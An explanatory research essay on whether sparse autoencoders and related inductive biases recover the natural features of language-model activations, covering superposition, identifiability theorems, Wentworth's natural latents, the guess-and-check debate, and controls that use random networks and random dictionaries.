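# Evidence that simple inductive biases recover a network's natural features

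## Why a network can be taken apart in many ways, and what would make one way natural

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the list has 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. Later layers use these numbers to compute their own, so explaining what the network does requires finding out what the numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this, usually begins by splitting the activations into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as carving a network "at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions.

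Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are poor candidates for a network's natural parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses. On the usual account, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that the network adds to its activations in a larger or smaller amount when the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the classic illustration, which uses the vectors that language models assign to words: "king" minus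 "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats this account as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A list of 768 numbers can represent at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than this by letting the directions overlap. A reading along one direction then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it, and this interference stays small only if few features are active at once.

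Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They place red, green and blue in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that three features share two dimensions. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three may be present, each point again represents a single colour, but only because colours that need all three, such as salmon and white, are excluded. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several things even where features do not outnumber them.

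### The same activations, written differently

We can write a network's activations as x = Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions and the entries of z are the strengths of each feature. For any invertible matrix R, x = (AR)(R⁻¹z) also holds. The new directions AR and the new code R⁻¹z reproduce the activations exactly on every input, so no amount of data is evidence for one description over the other.

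The same ambiguity exists inside the network. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a random invertible transformation to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, and the model will behave identically with entirely different axes. Some layers do single out particular axes. A layer that applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, treats each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two perpendicular feature directions are turned by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

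Most people still feel that some descriptions are better than others. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat+car" and "cat−car" look like mixtures. But we can recover the originals from the mixtures as easily as the other way round, so something other than the algebra must make "cat" the better unit.

Statistics alone cannot, in general, identify the natural decomposition. Even if the true factors behind the data vary independently, a method that looks for independent factors may not find them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors are still independent and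 have exactly the same distribution as before. This is intuitive for a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, but the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would visibly change. A method that sees only the data cannot distinguish the original factors from the scrambled ones, so its answer cannot be right for both.

The theorem allows arbitrary nonlinear scrambling. When the mixing is linear and the independent factors are not Gaussian, a classical technique called independent component analysis does recover them. Recovery relies on both of those assumptions. An appendix to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) states that identifiability depends on which transformations of the answer still fit, and that ruling out more of them generally requires stronger assumptions.

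Locatello and colleagues concluded that the task needs inductive biases, not that it is hopeless. These biases are preferences for some solutions over others that fit equally well, and they are needed for both the method and the data. A bias in the method narrows the candidates to a specific set of solutions, and a bias that suits the data makes those solutions match the process that produced it. It is easy to build a bias into the method, but doing so doesn't show that the bias suits the data.

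Their experiments support this. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets whose true factors they knew, with 50 random seeds for each setting (a seed fixes the random numbers from which training starts). The methods did impose the statistical properties they were designed to impose. Yet the seed and the strength of the constraint seemed to affect the quality of the result more than the choice of method did, and the team could not identify the good models without the true labels. These were small image models, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. But a language model, too, can satisfy a constraint without finding the true factors.

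### What a preference for sparsity buys

Interpretability researchers most often use a preference for sparsity. When two descriptions fit equally well, they choose the one with fewer active features.

Suppose a network has two features and exactly one is on at any time. Along the original axes, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the codes for the same activations become (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707). Both descriptions are exact, and every code has Euclidean length 1, so we can't use reconstruction or length to choose between them. But the absolute values in each code sum to 1 along the original axes and 1.414 along the turned ones, so a preference for the smaller sum selects the original features.

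If the two features are always on together, the code along the original axes is (1, 1), with a sum of 2. Along the turned axes it is (1.414, 0), with a sum of 1.414, so the same preference for a smaller sum now leads to the mixture.

Between these extremes, if both features are on in a share q of inputs and exactly one is on in the rest, the average sum is 1 + q along the original axes and 1.414 along the turned ones. Among all rotations, the preference for sparsity therefore favours the original features when they occur together in fewer than about 41 percent of inputs, and the mixture above that. Whether sparsity finds the two features thus depends on how often they occur together, even though they are equally distinct on either side of the threshold.

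Even this threshold disappears when the dictionary has room for more entries. If we keep the two original directions and add a third along their mixture, every input with both features on has a sparsity penalty of 1.414 instead of 2, however rare such inputs are. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active entries to describe a blue square. If the dictionary instead has an entry for each of the nine combinations, it needs only one, so it is sparser, but it no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

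If two properties always occur together, it is debatable whether mixing them is even a mistake, because nothing in the activations distinguishes them. Only the computation could reveal that there are two, for example if later layers treated them differently once a researcher had made one occur without the other. This is one reason why evidence about what a network does with a feature should be weighed separately from evidence about when the feature is active.

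### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, turns this preference into a training procedure. It is a small network that takes the activations x of another network, converts them into a much longer code z, and tries to rebuild x from it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two common versions side by side. In the older one, which they take from Bricken and colleagues, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are:

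z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and training adjusts all four. The columns of D form the dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction in D and a strength in z. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the summed absolute size from the example above, and λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a sparse code. Bricken and colleagues give every direction in the dictionary length 1. Without a rule like this, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and enlarging D to compensate.

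The L1 penalty is a stand-in for counting active latents, but it also pulls every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. The second version, TopK, sets the number of active latents directly. The encoder becomes z = TopK(E(x − b)), which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues obtained better reconstructions this way at a given level of sparsity. However, TopK assumes that simple and complex inputs have the same number of active features.

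Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues used a plain encoder instead of a stronger algorithm for finding sparse codes, partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network, with its simpler machinery, could not itself access. The plain encoder is therefore a second inductive bias, alongside sparsity.

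Bricken and colleagues justify sparsity with a claim about the data, the long-standing hypothesis that many of the variables that matter in the world are rarely active. A constraint of this general kind yields a unique answer under suitable conditions, as *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves for non-negative activations under a limit on their energy. However, a low loss does not show that the conditions hold. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could give every possible activation its own latent, and so achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity without capturing any structure.

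### Tests of naturalness

If the training loss does not distinguish natural features from tidy ones, evidence that a feature is natural has to come from something other than the loss. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of success and did not find one. Researchers use several partial tests instead.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same features from different random seeds | An accident of where training started | An error that every run repeats |
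| Same features from dictionaries of different sizes | A level of detail that the researcher chose | Features that every size misses |
| Same features from different training data | A peculiarity of one collection of text | A bias in the method |
| Same features in separately trained models | A quirk of one network | A quirk of data or method that the models share |
| Agreement with a known ground truth | A method that fails even where the answer exists | Whether real networks resemble the test case |
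| Simpler causal explanations | A pattern in the data that the network ignores | Other decompositions that explain as much |

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call stability across seeds a prerequisite, because two runs that give different dictionaries cannot both have found the true one. They count two dictionaries as the same if only the order and sign of their entries differ. Stability across dictionary sizes is a stricter test. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and a set that changes with the size of the dictionary can hardly be all three. The features found also depend on the training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations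 had one.

All four comparisons can succeed merely because every run has the same preference for sparsity. Agreement between methods with different biases is stronger evidence, and Barez and colleagues recommend looking for findings that hold across SAE variants.

The most direct test of a method is to compare the features it finds with the true ones, but this ground truth is also the hardest evidence to get. Researchers can invent features, mix them into artificial activations and check whether a method recovers them, as Nelson and colleagues did with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The true features of real language models are unknown, so Gao and colleagues instead listed 61 properties that a good dictionary ought to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and checked for a latent that matched each. They acknowledge that this method relies on strong assumptions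 about which features are natural, which is the question at issue.

The causal test is to intervene on a feature and observe the effect. Barez and colleagues divide it into necessity (removing the feature removes the behaviour), sufficiency (switching it on produces the behaviour) and specificity (it affects only that behaviour). One of the latents in the Bricken study is active on Arabic script. When the team removed it, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters; when they held it at a high value, the output changed accordingly. The SAE received no information about the model's outputs during training, so this result is independent of the sparsity that produced the latent. Simplicity depends on the number of parts, so a decomposition gains credit if a few latents with few connections account for a behaviour that would otherwise take hundreds of neurons to describe.

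The table does not include readability to humans. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well on a common automated measure, although it is far too broad. Shi and colleagues add that the network may not use a feature even if the feature has a good description in words. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A natural feature can also be unreadable. Elhage and colleagues observe that a network that predicts protein structure may rely on some chemical regularity for which nobody yet has a concept.

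A decomposition can also pass one test and fail another. If two features are always on together, every seed will produce the same mixture of them, so the result is stable but misses both. Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs can share all their directions and still activate different ones on a given input, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. On Pythia-160M, their variant with the lowest reconstruction error (0.148, against 0.166 for a standard TopK SAE) had a less repeatable dictionary than the standard SAE, with an average similarity between runs of 0.797 against 0.813. Causal success does not guarantee uniqueness either. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures, still unidentified, may also govern refusal.

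## The argument from natural abstractions, and the dispute over guessing

A constraint can lead to natural features only if the data contain natural structure. The best-known argument that they do is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that discards most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict something else.

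The first claim of the hypothesis is that small summaries of large systems exist. A sealed tank of gas may contain 10²⁵ molecules, but almost nothing about any one of them affects the far side of the room. Collisions scramble the details within a short distance, and the effects that reach further depend on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. The second claim is that different learners should arrive at the same summaries, because most of them have to predict similar things with limited memory and computation. A learner could in principle track every molecule, but only with enormous amounts of both. The third claim is that human concepts are largely summaries of this kind.

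These claims can fail separately. A system may have a compact summary that a particular network does not need to learn, and different networks may learn the same summaries even though people have no words for them. For a network to have natural features, compact summaries must exist in the world and the network must learn them. Whether people share those summaries affects only how easily we can interpret what the network has learned.

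Everyday word learning provides some evidence for the hypothesis. People often pick up a new word from one or two examples, which would be very hard if every possible grouping of things were equally likely to be its meaning. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also developed internal counterparts of some human chess concepts. Such cases show that learners' concepts overlap, but they don't show how much.

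### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell gave the idea a mathematical form, the natural latent. "Latent" has its statistical meaning here, a variable that one infers from data, and not an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two photographs of the same tree. Write H(A | B) for the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B, and I(A; B | C) for the number of bits that A provides about B to someone who already knows C. A variable Λ is a natural latent of the two parts if it meets two conditions:

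Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once Λ is known, one part gives no further help in predicting the other. Redundancy means that Λ can be worked out from either part alone. Each condition is trivial to meet by itself, since a complete copy of the data satisfies mediation and a constant satisfies redundancy. Meeting both is hard because Λ must include everything the parts have in common and nothing found in only one of them.

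Two variables that meet both conditions must determine each other. If Λ mediates and Λ′ can be computed from either part, then Λ′ = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ and cannot vary once Λ is fixed. Λ therefore determines Λ′. If Λ′ also mediates and Λ is also redundant, the same argument shows that Λ′ determines Λ, so the two variables carry the same information under different labels.

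Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, and the argument survives this:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Given Λ, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the sum of three shortfalls: how far Λ falls short of mediating, and how far each of the two parts falls short of revealing Λ′. This bound does not depend on how either learner works internally, so two very different learners that both hold nearly natural latents of the same parts can disagree only a little.

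For example, suppose someone draws a coin from a bag of coins with many different biases, and this one lands heads with probability 0.6. They flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. For anyone who knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so the bias mediates exactly. The bias is also nearly redundant, because either batch alone gives a close estimate of it. The share of heads in n flips has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is about 0.015 for 1,000 flips.

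Another learner might instead keep the share of heads in the first batch. This summary also mediates exactly, because the order of the flips contains no further information about the coin. The first batch gives it exactly, and the second gives it to within about 0.022. The two learners have chosen different variables, but their numbers will typically differ by only 0.015.

Other summaries don't meet both conditions. The result of the first flip is not redundant, because the second batch provides almost no information about it. Whether the coin favours heads is redundant, because 0.6 is more than six standard errors above 0.5. But it doesn't mediate, because someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can still use one batch to improve a forecast of the other.

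How closely two learners agree also depends on the amount of data. A thousand flips are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.600 from 0.601, so the learners may disagree on the third decimal. With 10 flips in each batch, the standard error is 0.155, so they may even disagree on whether the coin is fair.

### From the theorem to a network's features

The coin has a natural latent because we built the example around one, but some other data have none. For example, suppose two switches are each up on half of all days and agree on three days out of four. All four combinations of positions occur, so no varying fact about one switch follows with certainty from the other. Only a constant is redundant, and a constant does not mediate, because the switches are correlated. The theorem applies to natural latents where they exist, but it does not establish whether trees, sarcasm or legal liability are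 more like the coin's bias or the switches.

A network may not learn a natural latent even where one exists. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and a network with enough capacity can sometimes memorise cases that a better summary would cover. The theorem compares two learners that already have natural latents, so showing that training produces them needs a separate argument.

The largest gap in the argument is that the theorem fixes the information in a natural latent but not its format, which is most of the problem for a researcher who has to find the feature in a list of 768 numbers. A network could represent the coin's bias as a direction in its activations, as the cube of the bias, or as a tangled pattern across hundreds of neurons, and all of these would be the same natural latent. Likewise, if "cat" and "car" together form a natural latent, then "cat+car" and "cat−car" together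 form the same one. The theorem therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity of axes from the previous section, and a preference for sparse directions remains an extra assumption that needs its own evidence. Wentworth considers these differences of format irrelevant to what makes an abstraction natural, and has agreed that the early results did not address how a learner encodes one.

A richer choice of parts can narrow the gap. If some pairs of photographs share only a colour and others share only a shape, then colour is the natural latent of the first kind of pair, shape is the natural latent of the second, and a mixture of the two is the natural latent of neither. Natural latents can therefore separate two features when one sometimes appears without the other, and a preference for sparsity can separate them under roughly the same condition.

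### How far convergence should reach

Whether a variable is a natural latent can depend on how the data are divided into parts, which the definition takes as given. Suppose the second batch of coin flips is replaced with a record of whether each flip matched its counterpart in the first. No information is lost, since the second batch can be rebuilt from the first batch and the record. But the bias is no longer a natural latent. For a coin with bias 0.6, a head in the first batch has a 0.6 chance of a match and a tail only 0.4, so the two parts remain dependent even when the bias is known. The record alone is also not enough to identify the bias, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.4 both produce 52 percent matches.

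Wentworth answers that physics determines the parts. Causes act locally, so nearby things belong together, and no observer would naturally encounter a variable that mixes five distant places. This rules out the matching record, but perhaps not every case. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is a reasonable description even though it mixes all the particles. It is also unclear what should replace physical distance inside a network. Separate passages of a text are plausible parts, but nothing in a single layer's list of activations makes some neurons near and others far.

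Critics also doubt that learners agree mainly because of the world they observe. For example, two players might share a board of 36 squares, each of which they can flip between black and white. One scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for black squares in the middle and white squares around the rim. If both have limited memory, the first player has a use for the categories "top" and "bottom" and the second for "rim" and "middle", although they observe the same board in the same way. Differences in senses, memory or training data would have similar effects. If defenders may explain every disagreement by such a difference, the hypothesis reduces to the claim that identical learners learn the same things.

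One reasonable reply is that if both players use one board, each has to predict the other and so needs all four categories. Another is that the hypothesis's strongest claims are about capable learners with wide-ranging goals, while a narrow learner may use only some of the natural abstractions. Wentworth also makes the falsifiable prediction that natural abstractions form a discrete set. If so, learners may differ in which ones they have, but we should not find a continuous range of intermediate concepts. The board game is a thought experiment, so it shows how goals could shape categories but doesn't measure how much they do.

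The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a more modest proposal from 2026, accepts that learners converge but explains it differently, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast through water, but that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid solve the same problem with a very different body. Similarly, the hypothesis holds that learners under similar pressures in similar environments will often reach the same abstractions, but that a change of architecture or training may undo the agreement. On this view, natural latents explain one of several sources of convergence.

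Image classifiers show how such agreement can break down. Their categories closely match human ones on ordinary photographs, but someone searching for a disagreement can find pixel changes that people barely notice and that make a classifier label an apple a toaster with great confidence.

The two views predict the same result for most of the comparisons that are easy to run. Large language models have similar architectures, learn from overlapping text and train on the same task, predicting the next word. They might share features because any learner in this world would arrive at the same abstractions, or only because similar learners turn out alike. Similarity between these models can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers would need to compare learners that differ in senses, goals or design.

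But interpretability may not need the stronger view. Someone who wants to understand language models can manage with features that are natural for language models, even if a very different kind of mind would never arrive at them. The modest view does cast doubt on the assumption that a feature will keep its meaning when training changes or when someone optimises hard against it.

### Guess and check

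Wentworth is confident that the world has preferred categories but pessimistic about building them into a network by choosing an architecture or training penalty to make it interpretable from the start. Wentworth compares this to drawing a map of a city without visiting it. If the map is wrong everywhere, adjusting a few streets without visiting the city does not improve it.

Wentworth expects sparsity to disappoint in much the way decision trees did. Each tree is a readable series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which combine many trees, were popular in the 2000s. People could find some readable structure inside a forest but could not simply look at it and see how it worked. Much of the world is sparse, but that does not show that the L1 penalty from the previous section is the right way to get sparsity, or that the activations of a particular architecture are the right things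 to make sparse. If the details are wrong, the designer gets a mess and learns little more than that the guess failed, which is about one bit of information in a vast space of possible guesses.

Leo Gao, first author of the GPT-4 dictionary study described earlier, disagrees, citing SAEs as a counterexample. An SAE relies on one crude guess, that few features are active at once. If a guess had to be nearly right before it helped, SAEs would have returned meaningless sparse codes, which should be easier to find than meaningful ones. Instead, they returned features that seem closer to the true ones than neurons are. Gao sees later work that also made the connections between features sparse as a second step in the same direction, and concludes that researchers should keep adding constraints and checking whether the network becomes easier to understand. Gao grants that activation sparsity alone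 does not determine what the features are, and that too much of it is harmful.

This is a good argument against the claim that a guess must be nearly right to be useful. For example, the causal effect of the Arabic-script latent in the Bricken study would be hard to explain if the method had found only sparse but meaningless features. But readable latents alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because the near-random dictionaries that Shi and colleagues describe also scored well. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from structure that almost any dictionary would pick up.

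Gao's comparison with neurons is also less secure than it was. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, rather than only at what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be described concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. If that is right, SAEs had a smaller problem to solve than Gao supposes, and outperforming neurons is a harder test. It would not help Wentworth much, though, because readable neurons would support the hope of finding natural units with simple tools.

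One successful step also doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed. In the previous section's example of coloured shapes, continuing to push for sparser codes would produce entries such as "blue square", and the score would improve while the features got worse.

Whether iteration can work depends on how much researchers learn from a failed attempt. Suppose a good method requires twenty yes-or-no design choices to be right, so there are 1,048,576 possible designs. If researchers can test only whether the whole design is right, they will need about half a million attempts on average. If each correct choice produces a visible improvement by itself, about twenty tests are enough. Wentworth's pessimism fits the first case. Gao in effect argues that the real problem is closer to the second, because with SAEs one correct choice brought a partial gain while much else was still wrong.

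In any case, a real experiment gives more than one bit of feedback. The partial tests in the previous section each give a separate result. Failures can also be informative. For example, an entry for "blue square" shows which two properties the method has merged. A constraint's effect on performance may be another clue. A constraint that fits the way a network organises its computation should do little damage to performance and might even help, while one that works against it should do more damage, though poorly written software can also make a good constraint perform badly.

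The harder problem is whether such signals track natural features at all, and here experience partly supports Wentworth. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but could not tell what a lower, still nonzero error implied for understanding a model. The team learned far more from trying SAEs on concrete tasks, so guess and check needs a check that is independent of the guess.

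Two of the laboratories that invested most in decomposing networks have since changed their priorities. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced a move from complete reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct use in AI safety. The team was disappointed with progress, saw no sign that the approximation error of learned dictionaries would go away, and doubted that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. It had also expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of fully decomposing models to work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that models increasingly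 reason without writing their reasoning down. These reasons concern urgency, and would apply equally if natural features existed but were slow to find. DeepMind's results on unfamiliar data are more direct evidence, because a classifier built from a network's natural units might be expected to transfer well. The persistent error shows that the dictionaries are incomplete or take the wrong form, but does not establish whether the latents they do contain are natural. DeepMind still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, and does not rule out that the more ambitious programme could succeed with more time.

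## Sparse activations compared with the network's own neurons

A network's own neurons are an alternative to a sparse dictionary that requires no extra training. Most of the comparison concerns the MLP layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes one number from its input and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result determines how much of the neuron's output vector, a fixed pattern, is added to the residual stream, the running list of activations that later layers take as input. Like the ReLU in the first section, this function singles out the neurons' own axes. This gives some reason to treat neurons as natural units even without a preference for sparsity, so they are the baseline an SAE has to improve on.

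### The 2023 comparison

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons in a deliberately small model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely, leaving out 460 that never or almost never fired.

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated a sample of neurons and latents without knowing which was which. He wrote an interpretation of each one and scored it out of 14, with up to 5 points for how well it fitted the most active tokens (words or pieces of words) and up to 3 each for his confidence in it, how well it fitted the effects on the model's output, and how specific it was. The team divided each neuron's or latent's activation range, from zero to its highest value, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because many neurons that respond to several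 things seem to respond to only one when a rater sees just their strongest activations.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which the language model Claude used written explanations to guess which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

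Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic-script latent from the earlier sections is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In a replication on another one-layer model, Neel Nanda found that about 92 percent of latents had directions spread across more than ten neurons, so the SAE was doing more than picking out the best neurons.

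This is strong evidence that latents were more readable than neurons in this model, although it comes from 412 rated intervals, one rater and a very small network. The dictionary was also incomplete, since replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

The same study found that sparsity alone did not stop individual neurons from responding to unrelated things. Before settling on SAEs, the team trained models whose own neurons were sparsely active, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition.

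A toy example shows why. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training to predict text would generally favour such mixtures even without superposition. SAEs minimise squared error instead, which doesn't necessarily create the same incentive.

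Like the rotated axes in the first section, this can give a neuron several meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes two other ways this can happen: features may not be directions, or a representation may have no separate features at all.

### Readable latents from untrained networks

Readable latents aren't enough to show that an SAE has found what training produced if it also finds them in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues approximated such a network by shuffling the entries within each of their model's weight matrices. The SAE still found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the team could make little sense of the others.

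Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model's original starting weights and fresh random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with and without the trained word vectors. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents per token on every version. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the team tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the tokens that activated each latent.

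For the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped. In a further control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect when structure is absent, but a network can score well without having learned any structure. For the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, which agrees with the 2023 control.

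Random networks yield readable latents because they preserve much of their input. If the input is a sparse mixture, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse code z. An SAE can then recover information about the text that the network passed along unchanged. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

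Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the readability scores did not show. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, they still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features, and they cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

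*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people, and some of its brain regions appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that researchers should test an interpretation against explicit alternatives, such as a different account of what the network computes.

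A readable latent shows that the activations preserve some regularity in the text that a direction and a threshold can detect. A researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained one to show that training put the regularity there, and intervene on the activations to show that the network uses it. Intervention showed that the network uses the Arabic-script latent, but the median score of 12 is not evidence that it uses the thousands of others.

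### Dictionaries with random directions

One can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, which were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

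When every feature was equally common, three recent designs explained about 67 percent of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them. All four designs encourage sparse codes, but BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across many inputs, while TopK fixes the number for each input. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to this stricter limit.

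They then let the features' frequencies vary by a factor of more than 10,000, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. TopK now recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variation. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had suggested that rare features can disappear because an SAE can gain more by giving a latent to a frequent combination of common features than to a rare feature. But the features here were independent, so rarity alone can be enough to make an SAE miss them. A preference for sparsity can thus recover the true features almost perfectly or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether its details match the data.

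Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so the SAE could learn only the point at which each latent switched on and the direction it added.

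| Version of the SAE | Share of variation explained (JumpReLU design) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK design) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that stayed near its random start also scored 0.88 for readability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But its latents could still turn by about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions), which is enough for a latent that starts at right angles to a feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version may therefore have learned a good deal about the features.

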